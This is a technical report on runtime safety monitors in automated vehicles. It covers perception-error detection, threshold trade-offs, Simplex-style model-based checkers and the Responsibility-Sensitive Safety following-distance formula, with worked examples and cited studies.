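# Runtime safety monitors in automated vehicles: deciding by human operator, policy layer or model-based checker

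## What does a runtime monitor decide?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Many of its parts are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote, as in older software. Learned components work well most of the time but sometimes fail without warning. A runtime monitor is a component that watches their inputs, outputs or internal states during driving and signals when an output may be unsafe. The signal does not itself change what the vehicle does. Something else has to weigh it against the output and decide what the vehicle does next, and engineers have given that job to people, to written rules and to software that tests the output against an explicit model.

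### From sensor to steering

*Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) divides the classic design into a chain of perception, prediction, planning and actuation (which most engineers call control). Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar points (distances measured with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, heading and speed. Prediction gives each object a likely future path. Planning picks a path for the vehicle, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A monitor that reads the whole chain has to handle very different kinds of data, because the number of detected objects changes from moment to moment, while planning and control produce paths and commands. *EvoEye* (2026), which proposes such a monitor, starts from this difficulty.

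An error in one stage carries through to later stages. If perception misses a cyclist, prediction computes no path for them and the planner treats the space as free. The vehicle can then hit the cyclist even though every later stage worked as intended.

When *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) described this loop, machine learning was used mostly for perception, and planning usually relied on conventional control software. Learned components have since spread beyond perception. In Waymo's driverless taxis, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, adds hints about rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. A learned decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the taxi. Some developers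 go further and train one end-to-end network that maps sensor data directly to driving. Nvidia supplies such a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA and runs conventional driving software alongside it (Kani, *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*).

In a chain of modules, a monitor can inspect the intermediate object list and compare it with other evidence. In a pure end-to-end network, it has only the inputs, the outputs and internal values that are hard to interpret. Waymo keeps explicit objects and road layouts inside its large model partly so that the vehicle can validate outputs while it drives.

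### Why testing before release falls short

Conventional safety engineering checks a part against a complete description of what it should do, but nobody has such a description for a pedestrian detector. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, point out that engineers can state the goal of detecting pedestrians but cannot translate it into requirements on pixels that cover every posture and visual condition. In practice the labelled training images serve as the specification, as Cheng and colleagues noted, so anything missing from the images is also missing from the specification.

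The supply of rare situations also has no obvious end. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash that arose from the combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. Aslam and colleagues quote an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving might take 6.62 billion kilometres or more. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's entire driverless record at over 200 million miles, roughly a twentieth of that distance. Waymo accepts that it cannot find every edge case on the road, and uses simulation to encounter some of them first. Simulation helps a great deal, but only with situations that a person or a generator has produced.

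A third difficulty is that a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Classifiers usually attach a score to each answer, but rejecting answers with low scores is an unreliable safeguard, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024). The score typically comes from softmax, which rescales the network's raw outputs so that they add up to one. The result looks like a probability, but the calculation does not make it a trustworthy one, and wrong answers often have high scores. Larger models have not removed the problem. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate. He was arguing against rivals who rely on a single end-to-end system, so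 he had a commercial interest in the point, though it agrees with the survey.

Testing still has value. Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. But a runtime monitor checks whether the object list the software produced a tenth of a second ago is right, which an average over many trips cannot establish.

### Detecting, deciding, falling back

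Runtime monitors come from fault tolerance, an older engineering tradition in which designers accept that faults will occur and try to stop them from causing accidents. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) places monitors in this tradition, as a safeguard in addition to verification before release. In a simple industrial example from Ferreira and colleagues, a mobile robot must not collide with a person, so its monitor only compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses.

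A road vehicle cannot borrow that monitor unchanged. A simple laser reading does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a car ahead in moving traffic, for which it may only need to slow a little. A vehicle that stopped for everything its laser touched would hardly move. The work therefore splits into three steps:

1. Detection produces a sign that something may be wrong. Two sensors disagree, for example, or an object vanishes between one frame and the next.
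2. Decision integration combines that sign with the learned component's output and settles whether the vehicle acts on the output.
3. The fallback is the simpler behaviour that the vehicle uses if it rejects the output, such as a lower speed, a more basic driving program or a stop.

Most research has focused on detection. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies of monitors for learned perception usually do not investigate what should happen after the monitor raises an alert. This is a serious gap because fallbacks have their own risks. Handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

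Engineers therefore count both missed alarms, which are dangerous errors that the monitor does not flag, and false alarms, which are sound outputs that it does flag. Coverage is the share of dangerous errors that the monitor detects in time for something to be done. If a detector makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor flags 90 of them, but 20 of those flags come too late, the missed-alarm rate is 10% and coverage is 70%. Both measures count only dangerous errors because some errors, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp, may not change the vehicle's behaviour, while failing to detect a pedestrian who is crossing the road can kill.

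A more sensitive monitor generally misses fewer bad outputs but raises more false alarms. One standard research measure is how many bad outputs a monitor catches when its threshold is set to accept 95% of sound ones. At that threshold, a monitor on a detector that runs ten times a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. No vehicle could brake for each of those, so the second step has to do more than pass the alarm along.

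### Three ways to take the decision

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person's judgement forms part of the decision. That person may be in the vehicle or work remotely. Remote assistance is often confused with remote driving. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it.

A policy layer consists of written rules that map monitor signals and circumstances to a permitted driving mode or action. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a similar design in a keynote speech. The company's end-to-end model and its simpler, rules-based software run in parallel, and a "policy and safety evaluator" reverts to the rules-based software when confidence is low. This design depends heavily on how the evaluator measures confidence, and raw softmax scores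 would be a poor basis for the reason given above.

A model-based checker tests a particular output against an explicit model of the vehicle, its surroundings or the traffic rules. Waymo's taxis carry a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) among its techniques, so it is not a purely model-based checker. Rueß and Burton's case for a checker depends on building the monitor and its switch entirely with traditional methods, which takes the learned component off the safety-critical path. A partly learned checker therefore needs a further argument. There is still a reason to use learned components in a checker. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, identify the limited performance of verifiable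 monitors as a major bottleneck, and they derive conditions under which a monitor may use learned outputs without losing its formal guarantees.

Real designs combine human operators, policy layers and model-based checkers. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, one monitor compares the outputs of several perception networks inside a "safe zone", an area around the car that changes with its speed and steering angle. A second monitor flags scenes unlike the training data. The vehicle's software is supposed to respond by excluding a suspect network, switching to a simpler lidar program that uses no machine learning, or stopping the car. Problems it cannot resolve go to a remote operator.

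The team tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, and the lidar network assigned it no vehicle class. Once the box entered the safe zone, the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The training data contained no examples of people lying down, and the second monitor also triggered a stop. After retraining on the recorded scene, the network recognised the person and the monitor did not trigger.

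In both tests, the decision rule was to stop if a monitor raised a flag. The full design uses a majority vote among networks, but the test car had only two, which cannot form a majority when they disagree. The tests were qualitative and ran each monitor separately, and the team had not yet validated the switch to the simpler lidar program. The tests show that the monitors can raise a flag in a moving car, but they give no rate of missed or false alarms.

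### Who has to respond to a failure

A manufacturer cannot choose freely among a human operator, a policy layer and a model-based checker, because the type of vehicle determines whether a person is available to decide. The usual reference, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts systems into levels by who performs the driving task and who performs the fallback. The levels describe the roles that the design assigns, so a driver who ignores the road still has the driver's role.

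At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises throughout. SAE International does not count this as an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. The person need not supervise but must respond when the ADS requests it, and the ADS can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 the ADS must perform the fallback itself, and its maker may prevent passengers from taking over if that reduces the risk of a crash.

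A Level 4 vehicle must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when it cannot continue its trip safely. It might pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or stop in the lane if nothing better is possible. The terminology is still changing. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026. A draft amendment from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

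Under SAE International's definition of a system failure, a momentary lapse caused by a Level 2 system's inherent design limits does not count as a failure if the system can otherwise perform its part of the task. The driver is expected to cover the lapse. At Levels 3 and 4, avoiding crashes is part of the ADS's job, so the ADS must handle the same lapse itself.

### A pedestrian disappears for half a second

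Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps off the kerb into its path 25 metres ahead. The detector, which runs ten times a second, reports the pedestrian once and then misses them for five frames. The planner uses only the current object list, so it plans for an empty street and holds its speed. A planner that carried recent objects forward would still account for the pedestrian during those frames.

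The car covers 7 metres before the pedestrian reappears in the list, now 18 metres away. Firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would stop the car in just under 14 metres. That leaves about 4 metres, or 0.3 seconds, before the brakes must take effect. A decider that acted when the pedestrian disappeared from the list would have had 0.8 seconds.

A Level 2 driver who is looking ahead can see the pedestrian, but can't see that the software has stopped detecting them. The only outward sign is that the car has not begun to slow, and a car that is about to brake looks the same. The driver can brake or steer at once, but must guess what the software will do. A Level 3 user may be looking elsewhere, and the lapse ends long before the several seconds that a request to intervene allows, so the user can't usefully decide how to respond to an error this short.

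A remote operator may have more information. The control centre that Aslam and colleagues built displays live camera and lidar data, the networks' outputs and a map of anomalies, and the operator can order an emergency stop. But before the vehicle stops, the alert has to reach the operator, who has to understand the scene and send the command back.

The policy layer receives only a flag, the car's speed and perhaps the type of road. If the lidar still registers an object where the camera's detector reports none, a rule could order immediate braking on a city street and gentler slowing on a motorway. The method for merging sensor data also contains such a rule. Cheng and colleagues describe two simple versions. A logical OR keeps an object in the list if either channel reports it, while a logical AND keeps it only if both do. OR keeps a pedestrian whom only one channel detects, but it also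 keeps every phantom object that either channel produces, and the car will brake for some of them. A rule that depends on a flag does nothing if no monitor raises one.

The model-based checker receives the planned trajectory, and its decision depends on the source of its model of the street. If the model uses the same object list as the planner, the pedestrian is missing from both, and the checker approves a path through the pedestrian. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes the monitored component and its monitor fail together. A checker with its own lidar processing could do better. The simpler program in Aslam and colleagues' design groups lidar points into clusters and fits basic shapes to them, such as a cylinder for a pedestrian. A checker supplied with that cylinder can reject the trajectory and start braking within the gap, without establishing that the object is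 a person. It would also brake for a harmless object of similar size.

Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the decoder that generates the taxi's trajectories also produces signals for validating them. How the layer would handle the lost pedestrian depends on how heavily it relies on those signals, which Waymo doesn't make clear in either of its two accounts.

A mixed design could divide the same half-second and its aftermath among the three deciders. The checker brakes, and the policy layer then holds the car to a lower speed until camera and lidar have agreed for a while. The remote operator gets involved only if the car has stopped and its software cannot confirm that the way is clear, by which time the pedestrian has probably crossed the road.

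## How can a monitor tell that perception is wrong?

Before release, engineers can count a detector's errors because people have labeled every pedestrian and car in the test images. A vehicle on the road has no such labels, and if it did, it would not need the detector. A runtime monitor therefore has to infer errors from indirect signs, such as an unusual image, two sensors that disagree or an object that vanishes. A monitor that relies on these signs can raise false alarms and miss real errors.

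### Three things to look for

Dario and colleagues, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three situations that researchers had often run together:

- Outside the ODD: the vehicle has left the conditions it is designed for, for example when a motorway system finds itself on a farm track. Fixed rules on position, speed or weather readings can detect this, and engineers can verify such rules.
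- Out of distribution: the conditions are permitted, but the input differs from the training data. Fog or a dirty lens may have changed how the scene looks, or the scene may contain something new, such as an animal that appears in none of the training images.
- Out of model scope: this particular model gives a wrong answer for this input. Another network trained on the same images would fail on different inputs.

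*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of a model's scope, the set of inputs x for which the model's answer f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x). A perfect monitor would accept every input in that set and reject all others. Nobody can compute the set on the road, because Ω(x) is unavailable there. In testing, where labels exist, engineers can count how many of the model's errors a monitor catches, and Guérin and colleagues argue that they should judge monitors by that count.

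The vocabulary is not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's answers normally depend. An input can therefore be out of scope even when the network answers correctly. In this report, the term means that the model is wrong.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

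Many monitors look for unusual inputs, on the assumption that a network does well on data like its training data and worse on other data. Guérin and colleagues showed that this assumption holds only loosely, using a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The network classified 93.7% of unaltered test pictures correctly, 80.4% when their brightness was doubled and 37.9% when it was quadrupled. A monitor that rejected every picture at double brightness would therefore discard about four right answers for each error it caught. The network also misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog, and a monitor for unusual inputs would not be expected to reject an ordinary test picture.

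The team then simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, using the known labels, across 27 sets of unusual images and two networks. The easiest case for such a detector is a picture of something outside the network's classes, since the network cannot be right about it. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also failed on ordinary pictures. It did worse on images that the team had blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. These were small pictures of single objects, so the percentages don't carry over to road scenes, but the same problem can occur there. A perception network can overlook a half-hidden pedestrian on a clear day, and a detector of unusual inputs would not flag the error if the scene was much like thousands in the network's training data.

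### A trial on runway images

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each of the three situations and ran them in sequence. Their application was aviation, where a small detector had to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector made errors in 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways.

The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach path. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and flagged values that were extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor checked the detector's internal values. The team had stored these values for correct detections and drawn boxes around the clusters they formed. The monitor flagged any detection whose values fell outside every box.

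| Monitor | Share of the detector's errors caught | Share of sound images wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| Out of distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Out of model scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three in sequence | 48% | 39% |

These percentages are recalculated from the team's results, which are shares of all images. Together, the monitors caught errors in 9.7% of all images and wrongly rejected sound images that made up another 31.1%. A monitor that rejected images at random would have roughly the same figure in both columns, and the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors came close to that. An ODD monitor still has a purpose, since a system should not operate outside its design conditions even when it is right. But Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject this many sound images are not ready for safety-critical use.

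A second experiment, better suited to the out-of-distribution monitor, used the same images corrupted with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable at that failure rate. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors, because the noise also disturbed the internal values it reads. In medium fog, however, the detector was still right on about three-quarters of images, and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 79% of those, so a car using it would lose most of its usable camera images.

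### Scores from the network itself

A monitor can most easily check the network's own confidence score, but wrong answers often have high scores, as Ferreira and colleagues warned. Researchers have therefore tried other measures of uncertainty. One method trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and compares their answers. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

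*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests dropout and a vote among five partly retrained copies of UniAD, an end-to-end driving network. Each method had to predict which of UniAD's planned paths would bring the car within a metre of another road user. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. The vote reached 82%, and dropout reached 64%.

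Feature-distance scores measure instead how far an input lies from the training data, as the network represents it. One common version works as follows:

1. Engineers run the training images through the detector and store its features, the internal numbers it computes for each image.
2. While the vehicle drives, the monitor takes the features of each new image and measures the distance to the fifth-nearest stored example.
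3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the image.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether this score could predict when a detector had missed a person in everyday photographs. Its AUROC was 54%, and two other scores for unusual inputs did no better. Most of the photographs in which the detector missed people were not unusual.

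The team's own monitor reached 93%. It compares the detector's features with those of a general-purpose vision network, and the team trained it on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed someone. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% across all photographs. The scores for unusual inputs raised that figure to 65.5% at most. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since those scores had no examples of failures to learn from, but a simpler monitor trained on the same labels raised it to only 69.1%. The monitor rejects photographs but does not find the people the detector missed, so a vehicle would still need a way to handle the rejected photographs. Running a second large network also takes time, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure. This delay is a greater problem for monitors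 built on language models.

A similar gap appears on driving data. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, examined a network that draws a lane map from camera images and another, called VAD, that plans the car's path. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's path or introduced a collision. Scores for unusual features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 50% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted errors in the lane map better, with an AUROC of 64% to 73%.

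Monitors trained on examples of failure did much better, and they did not need access to the network's internals. For VAD's failures, a monitor that used the internal planning features reached 84%, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 90%. For the lane map, the outputs alone gave 82.5%, compared with 78% for the internal features. Adding internal features to the outputs brought no clear gain in either case. If this holds for other networks, a manufacturer could monitor software bought from a supplier without seeing inside it.

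### Comparing independent channels

A monitor can compare several networks instead of relying on one network's assessment of itself. In the voting design by Aslam and colleagues, the monitor first discards every object outside the safe zone, because cameras and lidar cover different areas and their results would constantly differ for distant objects. It then compares the class, distance and dimensions that each network reports for the remaining objects. Engineers set the permitted differences through a hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong and how serious it would be. If the reports differ by more than that, the monitor raises a flag and the majority report is used.

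Voting among perception networks detects only disagreement, so it misses a common-cause failure in which every network overlooks the same pedestrian. Using different sensors makes this less likely, but networks trained on recordings of the same streets can still fail in the same situations. A channel with formally verified obstacle detection would be a stronger check on the others.

The anomaly monitor in the same design looks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning scenes unlike those in the training data. It uses techniques such as autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild ordinary images and that rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. In one of the team's examples, a cyclist is doing a wheelie. If the training data contained nothing similar, the monitor should flag the scene even if the detector still recognises the cyclist.

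### Comparing one moment with the next

A monitor can check consistency over time with only one channel. It keeps a record of each object, predicts where it should appear in the next frame and looks for a match. If a pedestrian disappears in the middle of the road, or is reclassified as a traffic sign and then as a pedestrian again, perception is probably wrong. Such a monitor would have detected the loss of the pedestrian who vanished from the list for half a second.

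Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe a perception failure in a driving simulator. The car turned a corner into low sun, and glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds. The detector missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor had tracked the pedestrian before the turn, and it raised a flag at once because the pedestrian had disappeared from the detections without leaving the monitored area.

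The method fails if the detector never reports the pedestrian, since the monitor then has no earlier record to compare with. It also misses persistent errors, because they are consistent over time. It raises false alarms when an object really does disappear from view, such as a pedestrian who walks behind a van, unless the monitor also tracks which areas the sensors cannot see.

### Rules with a time limit

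Yang and Wang's framework, called FAME, turns checks of this kind into formal rules. Engineers write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured quantities may change over time. One of the paper's examples is:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always", and F[0, 0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever an object classed as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A program translates the rule into monitoring code, which keeps a short record of recent values and updates its result with each new frame. The code reports whether the detector's output has broken the rule and by what margin. In the team's test, it used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

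In that test, any object classed as a pedestrian in a 30-metre cone ahead had to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The team ran 100 ordinary simulated drives and 100 hard ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the hard drives, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures (93.5%). It raised no false alarms in the ordinary drives, but with only 100 of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Yang and Wang report no false-alarm figure for the hard drives, where false alarms are most likely.

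The 93.5% figure leaves out any dangerous error that the monitor's requirement does not cover, because the team logged a failure whenever the detector's output broke that same requirement. The requirement also applies only to objects that the detector has already classed as pedestrians. If the detector never classes a pedestrian as one, the condition is false and the requirement counts as satisfied.

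In both missed failures, the detector confidently gave the pedestrian another label, such as "statue". Yang and Wang propose a further rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian a statue. This works in a simulator, which holds the true identity of every object. A car on the road would need another source for that information, so the problem of telling when perception is wrong remains.

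### Errors that matter to the drive

Task-aware monitors are designed to flag only dangerous errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts needless interventions as a loss of availability.

SPARQ, an early example, is a network described in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024). It takes the scene, the planned path, and the estimated position and speed of an object that perception has missed. It classifies the path as safe, risky or safety-critical, and can propose a safer one. To train it, the team deleted a road user from recorded Las Vegas traffic, let a planner choose paths through the altered scene, and scored those paths with the road user put back.

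SPARQ had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%, and ran 42 times a second. It caught 92% of the safety-critical paths, and 72% of the paths it flagged were safety-critical. The team compared it with a method that rejects any path crossing an area the missed road user could reach. The most cautious version of that method caught 99% of the critical paths, but only 30% of the paths it flagged were critical. However, SPARQ's figures assume that another monitor has already noticed the missed object and roughly located it, which is the harder part of the problem.

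RiskMonitor, a newer monitor by Xiong and colleagues, does not need that information. Its stronger version uses the driving network's internal values and its predictions of where other road users will go relative to the planned path. The team trained it on examples of plans that came too close to someone. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.91 across four driving networks, about the same as the 0.9 that Chakraborty and colleagues report for SPARQ. However, RiskMonitor is meant to detect dangerous plans whatever their cause, which is a different task from SPARQ's, so the similar scores do not show that the monitors are equally good.

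The result may also depend on experimental details. Advani and colleagues used the same public driving data and one of the same networks, VAD, and tried to predict when VAD's plan would pass within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. None of their monitors did better than about 70%. They did not supply explicit predicted paths for other road users, and they drew road users' outlines differently. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

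### Where to set the threshold

RiskMonitor's results for UniAD show that a lower threshold produces more false alarms. If UniAD produced 10,000 plans, 809 would come within a metre of someone, at the rate in the test data. The table applies the monitor's measured precision, the share of its flags that are right, at three settings.

| Dangerous plans caught | Dangerous plans missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
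|---|---|---|---|
| 243 (30%) | 566 | 19 | 93% |
| 405 (50%) | 404 | 237 | 63% |
| 566 (70%) | 243 | 955 | 37% |

Lowering the threshold to catch 50% of dangerous plans instead of 30% catches 162 more of them and adds 218 false alarms, a little over one for each extra catch. Going from 50% to 70% catches another 161 and adds 718 false alarms, more than four for each. The monitor catches the obvious cases first, and the remaining dangerous plans look more and more like the 9,191 sound ones.

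Even the most sensitive of these settings misses 30% of dangerous plans. It also flags about 10% of sound plans, and these false alarms probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames are similar. The figures are also uncertain. At the 70% setting, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 21% to 57%.

The right threshold depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. A manufacturer may accept many false alarms if the vehicle only slows slightly, but if it makes an emergency stop on a motorway, a threshold that produces few false alarms may be safer overall, even though it misses some dangerous plans.

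### Why a benchmark score is not a safety score

A typical benchmark for unusual inputs mixes ordinary test images with images from another collection and scores how well a monitor separates the two. The score does not depend on the detector's answers, so a monitor could score 100% and still accept every ordinary image on which the detector fails. The benchmark also does not reliably show which monitor is best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the one that caught the largest share of the network's errors did not have the same lead at finding unusual images.

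Scores based on real errors can mislead too. Advani and colleagues tested whether monitors could predict when VAD's planned direction would differ from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The best AUROC was above 92%, but the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, gave 79.5%, because these errors are much more common in turns than on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every monitor did little better than chance. The monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns, not to detect which turns were going wrong.

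These scores also ignore how the vehicle responds and whether a flag comes in time, so they do not measure coverage. A test in which the monitor controls a simulated car comes closer to measuring safety. When Xiong and colleagues made the car brake to a stop whenever RiskMonitor predicted a high risk, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. The scenarios were staged to threaten a collision, so these figures are not accident rates for ordinary traffic.

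*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests a method that corrects perception errors instead of flagging them. The method uses a model, built from data, of the real situations that could produce a given perception output. In 54 simulated scenarios, the car drove safely every time with perfect perception, but with learned perception it crashed or left its lane in 45. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of those 45 and did no harm in the other nine scenarios. In the 12 failures that remained, the perception errors fell outside what the model allowed for, so the method's safety guarantee no longer applied.

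## How does a model-based checker test a driving decision?

A model-based checker tests a planned manoeuvre by calculating its consequences, whereas a perception monitor checks for signs that the car has misperceived the road. The checker needs only the planner's output, so it works even when the planner is a network that nobody knows how to analyse. That makes the approach attractive for end-to-end driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, finds that most published end-to-end systems offer better benchmark results but no formal guarantees, and predicts that practical systems will need runtime checks.

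### A simple controller beside a complex one

Most of these checkers follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha first developed for control systems. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, describe its three parts:

- The advanced controller drives as much of the time as possible. It performs well, but engineers usually cannot see inside it or verify it.
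- The baseline controller is simpler and puts safety first, so engineers can prove how it behaves.
- The decision module switches to the baseline controller when the situation becomes critical, and back again afterwards.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive, however erratically, as long as the instructor can still step in. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021) that the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, in which a complex flight controller runs beside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Nvidia's pairing of an end-to-end model with rules-based software also resembles Simplex.

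The design works only if a safe action always remains available. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry at 20 m/s, and its baseline controller brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop. If the decision module runs ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. At a gap of 51 metres the car can still stop, but if the advanced controller holds the car's speed until the next check, the gap will be 49 metres, which is too short for the baseline controller to stop the car. The module therefore has to switch to the baseline controller at 51 metres.

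In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues write this condition as a set of states. The car must start in the set, and from every state in it the baseline controller must have a safe action that keeps the car in the set at the next step. The baseline controller can then keep the car safe indefinitely. The advanced controller needs no other restriction, provided that the decision module blocks any action that would take the car out of the set.

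A module that always chose the baseline controller would satisfy the condition, but the car might never get anywhere. The difficulty is leaving the advanced controller in charge as often as possible. If the module switches back to it too soon, the car can alternate rapidly between two styles of driving. Musau and colleagues return control only after the advanced controller has proposed safe actions for 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds. Eberhart and colleagues prove that a cap on the number of switches prevents endless alternation.

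When a checker rejects a trajectory, the car still needs another one to follow. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a verifier checks the trajectories from an end-to-end planner, and a separate recovery planner takes over if the verifier admits none of them. A car can still fail to complete its trip even if it avoids every collision, so *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check that the car can still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

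### Safe following distance

The decision module needs a test for when the situation is critical. At Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Each RSS rule pairs a condition with a proper response, a specific way of driving that avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition still holds. In Simplex terms, the decision module tests the condition and the baseline controller carries out the response.

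For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is that the gap exceeds

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead)

or zero, if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the car in front. The response time ρ is the delay before the rear car brakes, and the formula assumes that it accelerates at a throughout that delay. It then brakes at b_own, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at b_lead. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², the calculation is:

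| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.3 m |
| Braking from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Less the lead car's braking distance | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | | 40.4 m |

The car must stay about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving, behind the car in front. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that it brakes half as hard as the one ahead. If the checker assumed that both cars brake at 8 m/s², the minimum would fall to 12.8 metres. Cautious values make the car leave large gaps, which other drivers may fill, but if engineers choose optimistic values, the guarantee fails on a wet road.

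*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a computer-checked proof that cars obeying RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. The proof also applies to the program code, because the method that generates the code from the mathematical model preserves safety. But it holds only under the model's assumptions, including that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If that car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly, and a 40-metre gap may not be enough.

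Each driving situation also needs its own rule and proof. Eberhart and colleagues worked through the case of a car that has to cross several lanes and stop at a chosen place on the shoulder. Their rule assumes that nearby cars hold a constant speed. If one changes speed, a second decision module switches to the ordinary following rule, and the car no longer reaches its stopping place but still avoids a collision. The proof for this fallback assumes that no car hits it from behind.

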